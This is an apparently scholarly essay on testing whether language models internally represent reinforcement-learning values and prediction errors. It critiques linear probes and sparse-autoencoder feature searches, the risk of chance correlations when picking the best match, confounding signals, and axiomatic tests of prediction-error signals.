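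A probe can pass these controls and still find something that the network does not use. Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which some linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activity. Other researchers used probes to remove properties from a language model's activity, and removing a property that probes predicted accurately did not necessarily do much damage. But in another study, researchers shifted a model's activity slightly in the direction indicated by a probe for singular and plural subjects, and the model got better at making verbs agree. So probes sometimes find information that a network uses, but we can't tell from their accuracy when they have done so.

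### Why values and errors are easy to decode

Values are especially easy to decode because a Rescorla-Wagner value that starts at 0 is a weighted sum of past rewards. After $n$ plays, reward $i$ has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$.

For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the weights are 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The weighted sum of the rewards is $0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.8125$, the same value the round-by-round updates gave.

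Now imagine a network that never updates anything and only keeps a record of past rewards. Suppose a linear probe can recover each reward from the activity vector $x$, so that $r_i = u_i^\top x$ (leaving out constants). Then

$$Q_n = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\, u_i\Big)^{\!\top} x$$

The expression in brackets is another set of probe weights, so a linear probe will find the value in this network, even though the probe itself does the averaging. The learning rate also comes from the analyst. If the analyst had assumed 0.3 instead of 0.5, a probe for the resulting value would have worked equally well on the same activity.

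The network might instead keep only a simple average of recent rewards. Over a long series of independent rewards, the average of the last two correlates at 0.92 with a value updated at a learning rate of 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the average of the last 12 correlates with the value at 0.90. If a probe on a real network reached these correlations, most people would accept that it had found a value.

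This argument applies only partly when there are several machines. A reward then counts towards a machine's value only if the player chose that machine, and the reward's weight depends on how often the player chose that machine again afterwards. For a fixed sequence of choices, the value is still a weighted sum of rewards, but the weights differ from one run to the next. A single linear probe that works across runs therefore shows that the network has at least matched rewards to machines, though it could do so without learning from errors.

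Errors follow at once. If the reward and the value are each linearly decodable at the same token, with weights $w_r$ and $w_Q$, then

$$\delta = r - Q = (w_r - w_Q)^\top x$$

so the error is linearly decodable too, even if nothing in the network ever subtracts one from the other. In the example, the value before the fourth payout gives the rewards 1, 0 and 1 the weights 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, which makes 0.625. A probe could therefore get the fourth error from the record alone, as $1 - 0.625 = 0.375$. In a multi-step task, the value of the next state must be decodable as well.

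A probe may score highly on the prediction error without recovering the value. When payoff rates are fixed, errors and rewards correlate so strongly that a probe that recovers only the reward reaches an $R^2$ of $1 - \alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, this is 0.95, and only the remaining 0.05 depends on the value.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

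"The network represents value" can mean several things, each of which claims more than the one before it.

| Claim | Meaning for a value | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The activity at this token carries information about the value | A probe of any kind beats a constant guess on held-out runs |
| Linearly accessible | A weighted sum of the activity recovers the value | A linear probe does so |
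| Specific | The probe tracks the value itself, and not the last reward, the trial number or the next choice | Control series, predictors built directly from the prompt, and pairs of prompts that differ in one payout |
| Used | The model's choices depend on this activity | Changing the activity changes the choices more than an equally large random change does |
| In its assigned role | The activity does what the equations say a value does | Raising one machine's value makes the model choose it more often, by about as much as the softmax predicts |

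For a prediction error, the last claim would mean that changing the error proportionally changes the later value of the chosen machine, and that later choices change too.

In a bandit task, the network's activations are almost certain to contain information about the value, because the prompt includes every action and reward and the value is a function of them. A successful probe at a single token still shows that the network has gathered the relevant information there.

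Pairs of prompts give the sharpest test of specificity. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) counts the answer to a causal question as encoded only if a linear readout recovers it, the same readout gives the opposite answer when a minimal edit to the question reverses the answer, and sham and random directions stay at chance. In the four-round example, changing the first payout from 1 to 0 lowers the value by 0.0625 but the plain average of the rewards by 0.25. A probe's response to this edit would distinguish the two, but its response to changing the third payout would not, because that change lowers both by 0.25.

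A probe specific to its target signal should also keep working when the task changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about which action affects what, and after how long. On held-out families of problems, the final-layer probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.958, and 0.847 after they renamed the actions and states. When they changed the delays, its accuracy fell to 0.583, and that of a more flexible probe fell to 0.250. A value probe trained on only one set of payoff rates might fail similarly on another.

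Showing that the network uses a signal requires an experiment on the network. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) instead defines the "used" information statistically, as whatever the model's answer reveals about the true quantity. That definition is too broad here. A player that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss keeps no values, but its choices still reveal something about them, because recent wins raise both a choice's value and the chance of repeating it.

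### Probes in repeated games

A repeated game against a fixed opponent comes close to a bandit. Sobotka and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b play games in which each player picks A or B every round. The prompt lists the payoffs and all earlier rounds, but the model has to infer how often the opponent plays A. If that probability is $p$, and action B earns 9.6 points against A and 7.9 against B, then the expected payoff of B is

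$$9.6\,p + 7.9\,(1-p)$$

so an estimate of $p$ immediately gives a value for each action.

The researchers trained linear probes on middle-layer activity at the last token of the prompt and tested them over 800 games. The probes estimated the opponent's strategy significantly better than always guessing the average strategy. They also beat the model's own answers to direct questions in four of five tests across three kinds of game.

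To check that the probes were not doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained linear predictors on the raw information in the prompt. These predictors stayed near chance for quantities that require a nonlinear calculation, such as the game's equilibrium strategy, so for those quantities the network's activity clearly contained more than a copy of the prompt. For the opponent's strategy, the predictors did almost as well as the probes, because that strategy is nearly the same as the frequency of past actions. A bandit value is also a kind of running frequency, so a bandit probe needs this baseline and may not beat it by much.

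Sobotka and colleagues also calculated that acting optimally on the probes' estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. They attribute the lost payoff to a weak link between estimates and actions, and report that the models favoured particular action letters and responded only weakly when the researchers steered their activity towards a given estimate. But some of the loss may not involve the estimate. If payoffs are independent random numbers, half of all games have one action that is better whatever the opponent does. In the researchers' sample prompt, B always earns more than A, so the model's estimate of the opponent could neither cause nor prevent the mistake of picking A.

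Models of exploration also use uncertainty. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used sparse autoencoders instead of linear probes and found a feature in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 70B that correlated with uncertainty at 0.73. A model can do little elaborate computation by layer 2, and uncertainty about an option usually falls each time the player tries it, so the feature may mostly reflect how often a word has appeared.

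### Decodable information that behaviour does not follow

In the maze study, Okcu and colleagues trained probes to recover the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Before the model did any reasoning, the key and door probes were right on every held-out state. The position probe identified the exact cell only 34.8% of the time but was within one step 95.5% of the time. The model still often chose poor moves. In three examples it walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it had correctly answered that the way was blocked.

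They then computed each state's value as a weighted sum of the network's activity, with the weights fitted so that a softmax over the values of neighbouring states predicted the model's moves. They used these values to compute a belief-action gap, which is the value of the best move given the decoded state minus the value of the actual move. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, so the moves agreed better with the fitted values, even though the position probe became much less accurate, identifying the exact position only 13.1% of the time.

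The fitted values are the weak point of this analysis. Before reasoning, they predicted 29.2% of held-out moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. They model the agent's preferences so poorly that a move that differs from their prediction is little evidence that the agent ignored its own information. After reasoning, the values predicted 45.2% of moves, but they were fitted separately, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

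*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) gives a cleaner case, using small recurrent networks instead of language models. In one task, the network had to make a string of bits end in 1000, while the environment chose about half of the bits at random. A linear probe recovered how far the string had got towards that ending, with an accuracy 0.62 higher than always guessing the most common state, but the network earned only 41% of the best achievable reward.

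Allchin warns against concluding that the network ignored the state, and tested the point on a similar task, where the string had to end in 101. Editing the activity along the probe's direction changed the action as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. The edit worked better than a random one in three of the five runs and no better in the other two. Networks with the same design and training method can therefore differ in whether they act on a direction that a probe finds.

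Comparisons between a probe and a model's answers are harder to interpret. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified which capabilities a request required with 94.02% accuracy, while the model's own answers were 68.04% accurate. But the probes had a full training set and the model had only four examples in its prompt, so some of the 26-point difference must reflect what the probes learned from the extra data.

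*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) partly avoids this by adding the model's own output layer as a readout, which needs no training. On a grammar test of a 14-billion-parameter model, the output layer and the model's behaviour both scored 0.792, while the probe scored 1.000. The match between the first two suggests that the answer format did not cause the model's lower score, but the 1.000 still comes from a trained probe.

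A model's output scores can also contain information that its answer does not reveal. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which the label is 0 or 1, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score equal to the label minus 2. The model always answers 0 because the second score is always negative, yet that score identifies the label exactly. In a bandit task, a score gap of 2 gives the preferred machine a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 1 gives it 0.73. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model makes the same choice in both cases. A researcher should therefore check the probabilities as well as the choices before concluding that a value does not affect behaviour.

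### What probes are good for

Probes are still worth using, mainly because without them researchers would have to guess where to intervene. A long prompt's residual stream contains hundreds of millions of numbers, and a map of probe scores can narrow the search to a few blocks and tokens where a lesion or an edit is worth trying.

A probe's failure can be more informative than its success. Allchin trained networks on 153 randomly generated tasks, and on 106 of them a linear probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state. A nonlinear probe reached half on only three of those 106. The same kind of network could represent the state when trained on it directly, so the failures are evidence about what these particular networks had learned. Reward could not have provided this evidence, because among nine tasks with clearly poor reward, the probe's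 advantage over guessing ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

Before counting a probe's failure as evidence against a signal, the researcher should show that the same procedure, with the same number of runs, can recover something that is surely there, such as the latest reward. Otherwise the probe may have failed because there were too few runs to fit it to vectors of 8,192 numbers.

The softmax account makes one prediction that a researcher can test without training a probe at all. The model's output layer scores each word with a fixed weighted sum of the final activity vector (after rescaling), so the difference between the scores for "B" and "K" is itself a linear readout. If the choices follow a softmax over values, then

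$$\text{score}(B) - \text{score}(K) = \beta\,[\,Q(B) - Q(K)\,]$$

plus a constant for any bias towards one machine. If the two sides don't rise and fall together across held-out runs, the value model is wrong, however well a trained probe does elsewhere in the network. If they do, the result mostly repeats the behavioural fit in finer detail, and a successful value probe at the last block adds little to it. Success in earlier blocks is more useful, because it shows where in the network the preference might take shape.

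## Finding candidate features with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is fitted to predict the regressor, so it can produce a prediction error by combining quantities that the network represents separately. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a set of directions from the network's activity alone, and the researcher then checks whether any of them tracks the value or the error.

### Training the autoencoder

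The researcher first runs the language model through the task and saves the residual stream at one block and one kind of token. An encoder turns each saved vector $x$ into a longer list of activations $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, which it adds to the rebuilt vector in proportion to its activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as

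$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is the sum of the activations, weighted by $\lambda$.

A case with one feature shows why this penalty produces zeros. Suppose the feature's direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, and the vector contains an amount $a$ of it. The loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an amount of 1 gives $z = 0.8$, and an amount of 0.15 gives $z = 0$. Prediction errors shrink as the learner's predictions improve, so the autoencoder may drop the small ones.

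With the loss as written, halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction halves the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector, so training can lower the loss by rescaling alone. To prevent this, implementations fix the lengths of the directions or, as in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, multiply each activation by the length of the feature's weight vector.

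Feature activations can't be negative, so one feature can represent both positive and negative prediction errors only if it stays active at a high baseline, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder may instead learn one feature for positive errors and another for negative ones. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a feature that tracks the positive errors perfectly and is zero otherwise will correlate with the full series at only 0.86. A search for the single best feature therefore understates the signal when the autoencoder has split it between two features.

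After training, the researcher discards features whose activation never varies, correlates the remaining "live" features with each regressor, and keeps the best-matching feature for each regressor.

### What a matching feature adds to a probe

Fitting a probe on Llama 3 70B to the prediction error means adjusting 8,192 weights. A sparse autoencoder feature's weights are already fixed when the researcher first compares it with the error, so the researcher can only choose which feature to use. It is easy to estimate how much that choice inflates the apparent fit.

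A probe can find the prediction error in a network that stores only the latest reward and the expected reward, because the probe does the subtraction itself. Training an autoencoder on the same activity doesn't require subtraction, so the autoencoder would more likely learn one feature for the reward and one for the expectation. A feature that tracks the error better than any reward signal alone could is therefore some evidence that the network has computed the difference. The correlation would have to be very high, because with fixed payoffs and a learning rate of 0.1, a pure reward feature would already correlate with the error at 0.97.

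A feature is also easier to manipulate, because the researcher can set its one activation to zero or push the model's activations along its one direction.

Failing to find a feature is less informative than finding one, because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activity and so uses its features to represent whatever varies most. A value signal could determine the choice and still be too small to get its own feature. Demircan and colleagues accept this limitation because language models tend to spread one concept over many entries of the residual stream, and because testing all 8,192 entries separately would require far more comparisons.

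### The features in Llama 3 70B

For the two-step task, Demircan and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks on 18,000 vectors from the "pick" tokens. These came from the standard task and the two variants whose rules change halfway. Running each of the three versions 100 times with 60 choices per run would produce exactly 18,000 vectors, which suggests that they trained on every choice and held none out. The loss they print differs slightly from the standard one because it squares the sum of the activations.

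Each autoencoder could learn up to 16,384 features, twice the length of the vectors, and had about 268 million weights, compared with about 147 million numbers in the training data. Only a few dozen features stayed live in each autoencoder, with the most in the middle blocks. Every vector comes from the same word in an almost identical sentence, so there was probably little to encode beyond the current state, recent moves and points, the position in the game and the coming choice.

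In these autoencoders, features that tracked immediate rewards, Q-values and prediction errors emerged gradually over the blocks. The feature that best matched the prediction error was in block 34, with a correlation of $r = 0.58$, which means the two share about a third of their variance. Plots from six runs of each version show the feature jumping at the same events as the error, such as when Llama entered an unexpected state or received unexpected points.

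The correlation of 0.58 is hard to judge against a perfect score of 1 because the regressor averages errors over four transitions. If errors were independent, even the textbook error would correlate with this average at only about 0.5. The feature could therefore be quite a good error signal, or it could track something else.

The researchers also plot a feature for the value of going left. Both the feature and the value dip at certain points late in the run, as they should when Llama reaches a state where left is the worse choice. But by then the values have mostly settled, so the value of going left depends almost entirely on the current state. A feature that only distinguished the apple state from the orange state could dip at the same points.

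Demircan and colleagues did not look for such features in Llama 3 8B, which played the two-step task at chance level. The comparison would have been useful because, if a model that had learned nothing from the rewards had features that matched equally well, the correlations in the larger model could not explain its learning.

### Watching other agents cross a grid

In their second task, Llama predicted the moves of other agents instead of making its own choices. The researchers trained 50 Q-learning agents to cross a 5 by 5 grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal, moving up, down, left or right. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and lost 1 point for each step that didn't reach it. The researchers gave Llama a transcript of an agent's moves and points, and recorded the probability it assigned to the agent's next move. Its predictions improved as the transcript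 grew.

This design avoids a weakness of the two-step study because the values and errors come from the program that generated the moves. Researchers don't have to guess a learning rate or ask whether Q-learning is the right model of the player. However, the regressors describe that program rather than Llama. A feature that matches them may be part of Llama's model of the program's behaviour, and Llama may use a different mechanism to learn from its own rewards.

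The researchers trained autoencoders on activity at the word "go", just before each move, for the first 320 moves of each transcript. Matches were closer than in the two-step task. In several blocks from block 40 onwards, some features correlated with the prediction error at 0.75 or more. Features also correlated more strongly with the agents' Q-values than with the immediate rewards that a myopic learner would track.

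They also compared Q-values with the look-up rule, which copies the best episode so far. In the original grid, the rule predicted moves about as well as Llama did. In a 7 by 7 grid with a random starting point in each episode, it fell to about chance while Llama kept learning. Features correlated better with Q-values than with look-up scores in both grids, and the gap was wider in the larger one. This is good evidence against the look-up rule, but little evidence against other ways of summarising the transcript, such as tracking how far each square is from the goal.

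The high error correlations are less impressive than they appear, because for this task the researchers averaged each error over the agent's whole history. Such an average changes more slowly as the history grows, though the researchers describe the extra smoothing as slight. If the individual errors were independent, the average after 160 moves would correlate at 0.71 with the average after 320, so the second half of the transcript adds little new information. The average also has a trend, because if values start at zero, the first errors are all −1, and errors shrink as the agent learns. Any feature that changed steadily with the length of the transcript would therefore correlate fairly well with the average.

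The same trend could explain why features also correlated highly with the myopic learner's errors. Those errors also begin at −1 and move toward zero, so one slowly changing feature could match both series without encoding either. Demircan and colleagues take the correlation with the myopic errors as a sign that Llama had learned the rewards too.

### The price of picking the best match

When a researcher tests many features and reports the best, the winner will look good even if none of them has anything to do with the regressor. Over $n$ independent observations, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of $m$ random draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the best chance correlation is roughly

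$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

A run of the two-step task has 60 choices, so 100 runs have 6,000. The table shows the formula's results for both numbers of choices, for one block and for all 80, assuming 30 live features per block. It also includes the raw entries of the residual stream for comparison.

| What the researcher searches | Number of candidates | Best chance correlation, 60 observations | Best chance correlation, 6,000 observations |
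|---|---|---|---|
| Live features, one block | 30 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Live features, all blocks | 2,400 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Raw entries, one block | 8,192 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Raw entries, all blocks | 655,360 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The formula gives a slight overestimate for 30 features. Over 60 observations, the strongest correlation, positive or negative, would average closer to 0.30 in absolute value.

The risk of mistaking a chance correlation for a real one depends mostly on whether the researcher pools the runs. With 6,000 pooled observations, even a search through every raw entry in every block would produce a chance correlation of only 0.07, so the autoencoder's smaller set of candidates barely reduces the risk. With the 60 observations in a single run, chance alone produces sizable correlations. Averaging the highest correlation from each of 100 runs doesn't help, because each one was selected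 for being high within its own run, so the average settles near 0.3 instead of near zero.

Slowly changing series make this worse, because neighbouring observations repeat one another. If independent errors are averaged over four transitions and a meaningless feature changes equally slowly, a run of 60 choices counts as only about 22 independent observations. The formula then gives a best chance correlation of 0.56 among 30 features, though the true average of the best correlation would be closer to 0.5. If the 0.58 in block 34 were an average of the best correlation from each run, it would barely exceed what noise produces.

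Demircan and colleagues describe such an averaging step for only one task, in which Llama learned sequences without rewards. They took the highest correlation in each run and averaged these across runs. They do not explain how they combined runs for the two-step and grid tasks. For the two-step task, though, they seem to have used the same feature in every run, since they refer to a single feature in block 34 and later switched off that feature. If 0.58 is that feature's correlation over all runs, whether pooled or averaged, it does not come from picking the best-correlated feature separately in each run, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

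The plots of the highest correlation in each block are harder to interpret. If they show averages of each run's maximum, chance correlations would raise every curve, and would raise it more in blocks with more live features. Comparing two regressors in the same block is safer, but only if both change at the same speed, because a slower series allows larger chance correlations.

To check that a feature's correlation with prediction errors isn't due to chance, a researcher could train the autoencoder and choose the feature on half of the runs, then report the correlation on the other half. This wouldn't rule out other explanations for the correlation. In every run of the standard task, prediction errors are large early on and shrink later, so a feature that only tracked how far the game had progressed would also correlate with them on the held-out runs.

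### Gemma, Qwen and the question of generality

The published version of the study repeats most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both models played the two-step task worse than Llama, but their features matched the task's regressors about as well as Llama's did. In the grid world, the results were more similar to the original ones. Both models learned to predict the agents' moves, and their features matched Q-values and prediction errors better than they matched the myopic alternatives.

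These repeats rule out an accident of one network's training as the explanation. But they cover only behaviour, decoding and correlations, and Demircan and colleagues report no lesions in the two other models. All three models were also given the same prompts, so a confound in the prompts or regressors would affect all of them.

The researchers trained new autoencoders for each task, which they list as a limitation because features from different autoencoders have no built-in correspondence. It is therefore unclear whether the features generalise across tasks within Llama. The best error feature in the two-step task was in block 34, while those selected in the grid task were in block 40 or later. If Llama had one general-purpose error signal, the same direction should track prediction errors in both tasks. Researchers could test this without training another autoencoder by measuring activity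 along the two-step feature's direction in block 34 during the grid task.

Autoencoders trained on ordinary text would allow the same feature to appear in many tasks. However, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, which studies Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model, notes that an autoencoder is not guaranteed to decompose unfamiliar vectors properly, and that its reconstruction errors make the language model perform worse. Training the autoencoder on the task itself avoids the problem with unfamiliar vectors. As a compromise, Demircan and colleagues suggest training on many different reinforcement-learning tasks or fine-tuning an existing general autoencoder.

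### A different game: exploration

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (NeurIPS 2025) applies the same search to a task with no points. The task is the video game Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations of its 720 elements work. Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25 elements on average in 500 attempts, people discovered 42, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177.

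Pan, Xie and Wilson compared the choices with two quantities. The first is uncertainty, which is high for an element the player has rarely tried:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $t_e$ is how often the player has used element $e$. After 100 attempts, an untouched element scores 2.15, and one that the player has used nine times scores 0.68. The second quantity is empowerment, an estimate of how many further discoveries an element opens up. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People relied on both, as did o1, whereas the other language models gave empowerment almost no weight.

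The researchers then trained an autoencoder on each layer of Llama 3.1 70B and looked for the feature that best matched each quantity. The best match for uncertainty was in layer 2, with a correlation of 0.73, but this feature may do little more than count words. The best match for empowerment was in layer 72 of 80, with a correlation of 0.55. The feature that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. The researchers infer from this order that Llama chooses early, based on uncertainty, before it has computed empowerment.

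That conclusion relies too heavily on where the correlations peak. A peak shows where one feature matches best, but the information may be present much earlier, spread across several features. Nothing in layer 1 determines the model's choice either, since the output comes from the last layer and activity in layer 72 can still change it. A feature in layer 1 could predict choices simply because it responds to words that the model tends to pick.

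The empowerment result is more useful as a warning against judging a feature's influence by its correlation. Llama's choices depended almost not at all on empowerment, yet the search found a feature that correlated with it at 0.55, nearly the same as the best error feature in the two-step task. Empowerment depends partly on what words mean, and a language model will represent the meaning of "human" whether or not it plays well. Setting this feature to zero further reduced the model's small reliance on empowerment, so the feature may have had some influence, but the correlation alone could not show how much.

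### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

Some researchers doubt sparse autoencoders themselves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A second language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 sampled features and used it to judge which words should activate the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that used the trained model but gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared.

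So an autoencoder can find explainable features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between random and trained networks when they measured how many different words activated each feature. Features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues also cite evidence in the method's favour, including a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

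Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They made artificial vectors of 100 numbers by adding up, on average, 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions appeared far more often than others, as seems realistic, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost exclusively the most frequent ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them.

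They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with versions in which part of the autoencoder was random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. In another, the directions were completely fixed from the start and only the rest could learn. The partly random versions came close to the fully trained ones on every standard measure:

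| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The probing result matters when searching for prediction errors because a correlation uses only a feature's activations and ignores the direction that the feature writes. An autoencoder with random directions can still learn useful activation patterns. So a feature could track the error closely even if its direction has little to do with where the network stores that error, and removing the feature would then remove the wrong thing. Korznikov and colleagues also cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of probing with these features, as evidence that autoencoders generalise poorly across tasks.

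The strongest reply comes from studies that test individual features instead of relying only on aggregate scores. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues found features that represent which task a prompt's examples call for. Adding such a feature's direction to the model's activations made the model perform the task without any examples. This is some reason to trust the feature, whatever the average score across thousands of others. The reply is only partial, because the partly random autoencoders also did well at targeted edits. A successful edit shows that a direction affects behaviour, but not that the network itself uses that direction as a unit. Selecting a task is also closer to an on-or-off choice than to a graded quantity, whereas a prediction error must have the right size as well as the right sign.

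These criticisms don't all apply equally to the Llama study. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for vectors of 2,304 numbers, so many different combinations of features could rebuild the same activity. Far fewer could do so in the Llama study, which had only a few dozen features for 8,192 dimensions. Thirty random directions would capture about 0.4% of the variance on average, so an autoencoder of that size can rebuild activity well only if it learns its directions. It is unclear whether Llama's autoencoders did, because Demircan and colleagues report the number of live features but not the variance explained. With so few features, one may also blend several signals, such as the last reward and the position in the game. The bias towards frequent features is a concern too, since large surprises are rare once the values have settled, although the two variants with changing rules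 should have helped.

The features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks mostly detect particular words. The word at the "pick" token never changes, so a simple word detector would be constant there and would drop out of the search. But attention in a random network still mixes in earlier words, including the points, and no one can say in advance how well that mixture would match a prediction error. A researcher could easily test this by feeding the same game transcripts to a copy of Llama with random weights, training the 80 autoencoders again and repeating the search. If the best feature in the random network came close to 0.58, the match in block 34 would depend little on what Llama had learned.

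## Telling a prediction error from signals that resemble it

A feature can correlate with the prediction error on held-out runs and still represent something else, because several other quantities rise and fall with the error in most learning tasks. The same is true of values. The table lists the main alternatives, each with a change to the task or the analysis that would separate it from the prediction error or value.

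| Signal | Why it can pass for an error or a value | What separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | With fixed payoffs, the error is the reward minus almost a constant | The same payout after a low and a high expectation |
| Surprise | Large errors of either sign are unexpected | A good and a bad outcome that are equally unlikely |
| Novelty | Values start at zero, so errors are often largest at first | A new machine whose payout the prompt has announced |
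| Time in the task | Errors shrink and values settle as the game goes on | New payoffs late in the game, or errors from another run |
| Repetition | A learner repeats the actions that have paid | A transcript that keeps repeating a poor action |
| Memory of the best episode | The best episode contains high-value actions | A start from a place that this episode did not visit |
| Preference (the probability of choosing an option) | It depends on differences in value | Payoffs that rise equally for every option |

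These changes are easy to make with a language model because the experimenter can write any transcript, including choices the model would never have made, and record the resulting activity.

### Reward up, expectation down

A true error must rise with the reward and, separately, fall with the expectation. The component test, which Katahira and Toyama ran on simulated brain signals, checks this by entering the two parts separately:

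$$a_t = b_0 + b_r\, r_t + b_V V_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $a_t$ is the feature's activation on trial $t$, $r_t$ is the reward, and $V_t$ is the value of the chosen action before the reward arrives. For a true prediction error, $b_r$ and $b_V$ have opposite signs and the same size.

Suppose a machine pays 2 or 8 points, and earlier rounds have led the player to expect 2 or 8. Four kinds of signal would then behave as follows:

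| Signal | Expects 2, gets 2 | Expects 2, gets 8 | Expects 8, gets 2 | Expects 8, gets 8 | $b_r$ | $b_V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Reward | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Surprise | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive errors only | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A sparse autoencoder feature that carries only the positive errors therefore still passes, with both weights halved.

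In a multi-step task, the regression needs a third term, the value of the next state, and the activation should rise with it. Demircan and colleagues correlated features with whole errors and did not separate the parts. They also compared the Q-learning error with the error of a myopic learner, which ignores the next state, but the two errors overlap heavily. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* shows how to deal with such overlap. If a signal follows only the simpler error, it should have no relation to the difference between the two errors once the simpler error is accounted for.

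In the two-step task, the myopic error and the Q-learning error differ only after the first choice, where the myopic error is always zero. An analyst could check whether the feature in block 34 still follows the Q-learning error on those transitions alone. The check needs errors from single transitions, because any window of four contains two transitions where the errors differ and two where they are the same.

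### Conditions that any error signal must meet

The component test still depends on a fitted model to estimate $V_t$, and a wrong learning rate distorts that estimate. In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, Caplin and Dean borrow a different approach from the economics of choice. Nobody can observe rewards or beliefs directly, so they ask what pattern a signal must show if it is a prediction error under any definition of reward and belief.

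The experiment uses lotteries with known odds and records activity when the player learns the result. The signal has to meet three conditions. Within one lottery, better outcomes must give higher activity. For one outcome, activity must be higher when the lottery was a worse one, because the player then expected less. And all outcomes that the player fully expected must give the same activity. (A signal that runs the other way, lower for good news, has to do so in the first two conditions alike.)

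The condition on fully expected outcomes rules out some signals that meet the other two conditions. For example, a signal equal to the reward minus 0.3 times the expectation rises with reward and falls with expectation. But it is 1.4 when 2 points are expected and received, and 5.6 when 8 are, while a prediction error would be 0 in both cases.

A signal is a prediction error if and only if it meets all three conditions, so breaking any one of them rules it out, whatever learning rate an analyst tries. In *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) applied the conditions to human brain scans. Activity in the striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex met them. Activity in the anterior insula did not, and further analysis suggested that this activity might reflect how salient an outcome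 was.

A later scanning study, *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, gives an example of such a signal. The anterior insula responded more to a pleasant liquid when the chance of receiving it had been 50% than when it had been certain, and more to the liquid's absence when the chance had been 50% than when it had been zero. The pattern was the same for unpleasant liquids. A signed error would have moved in opposite directions for delivery and absence.

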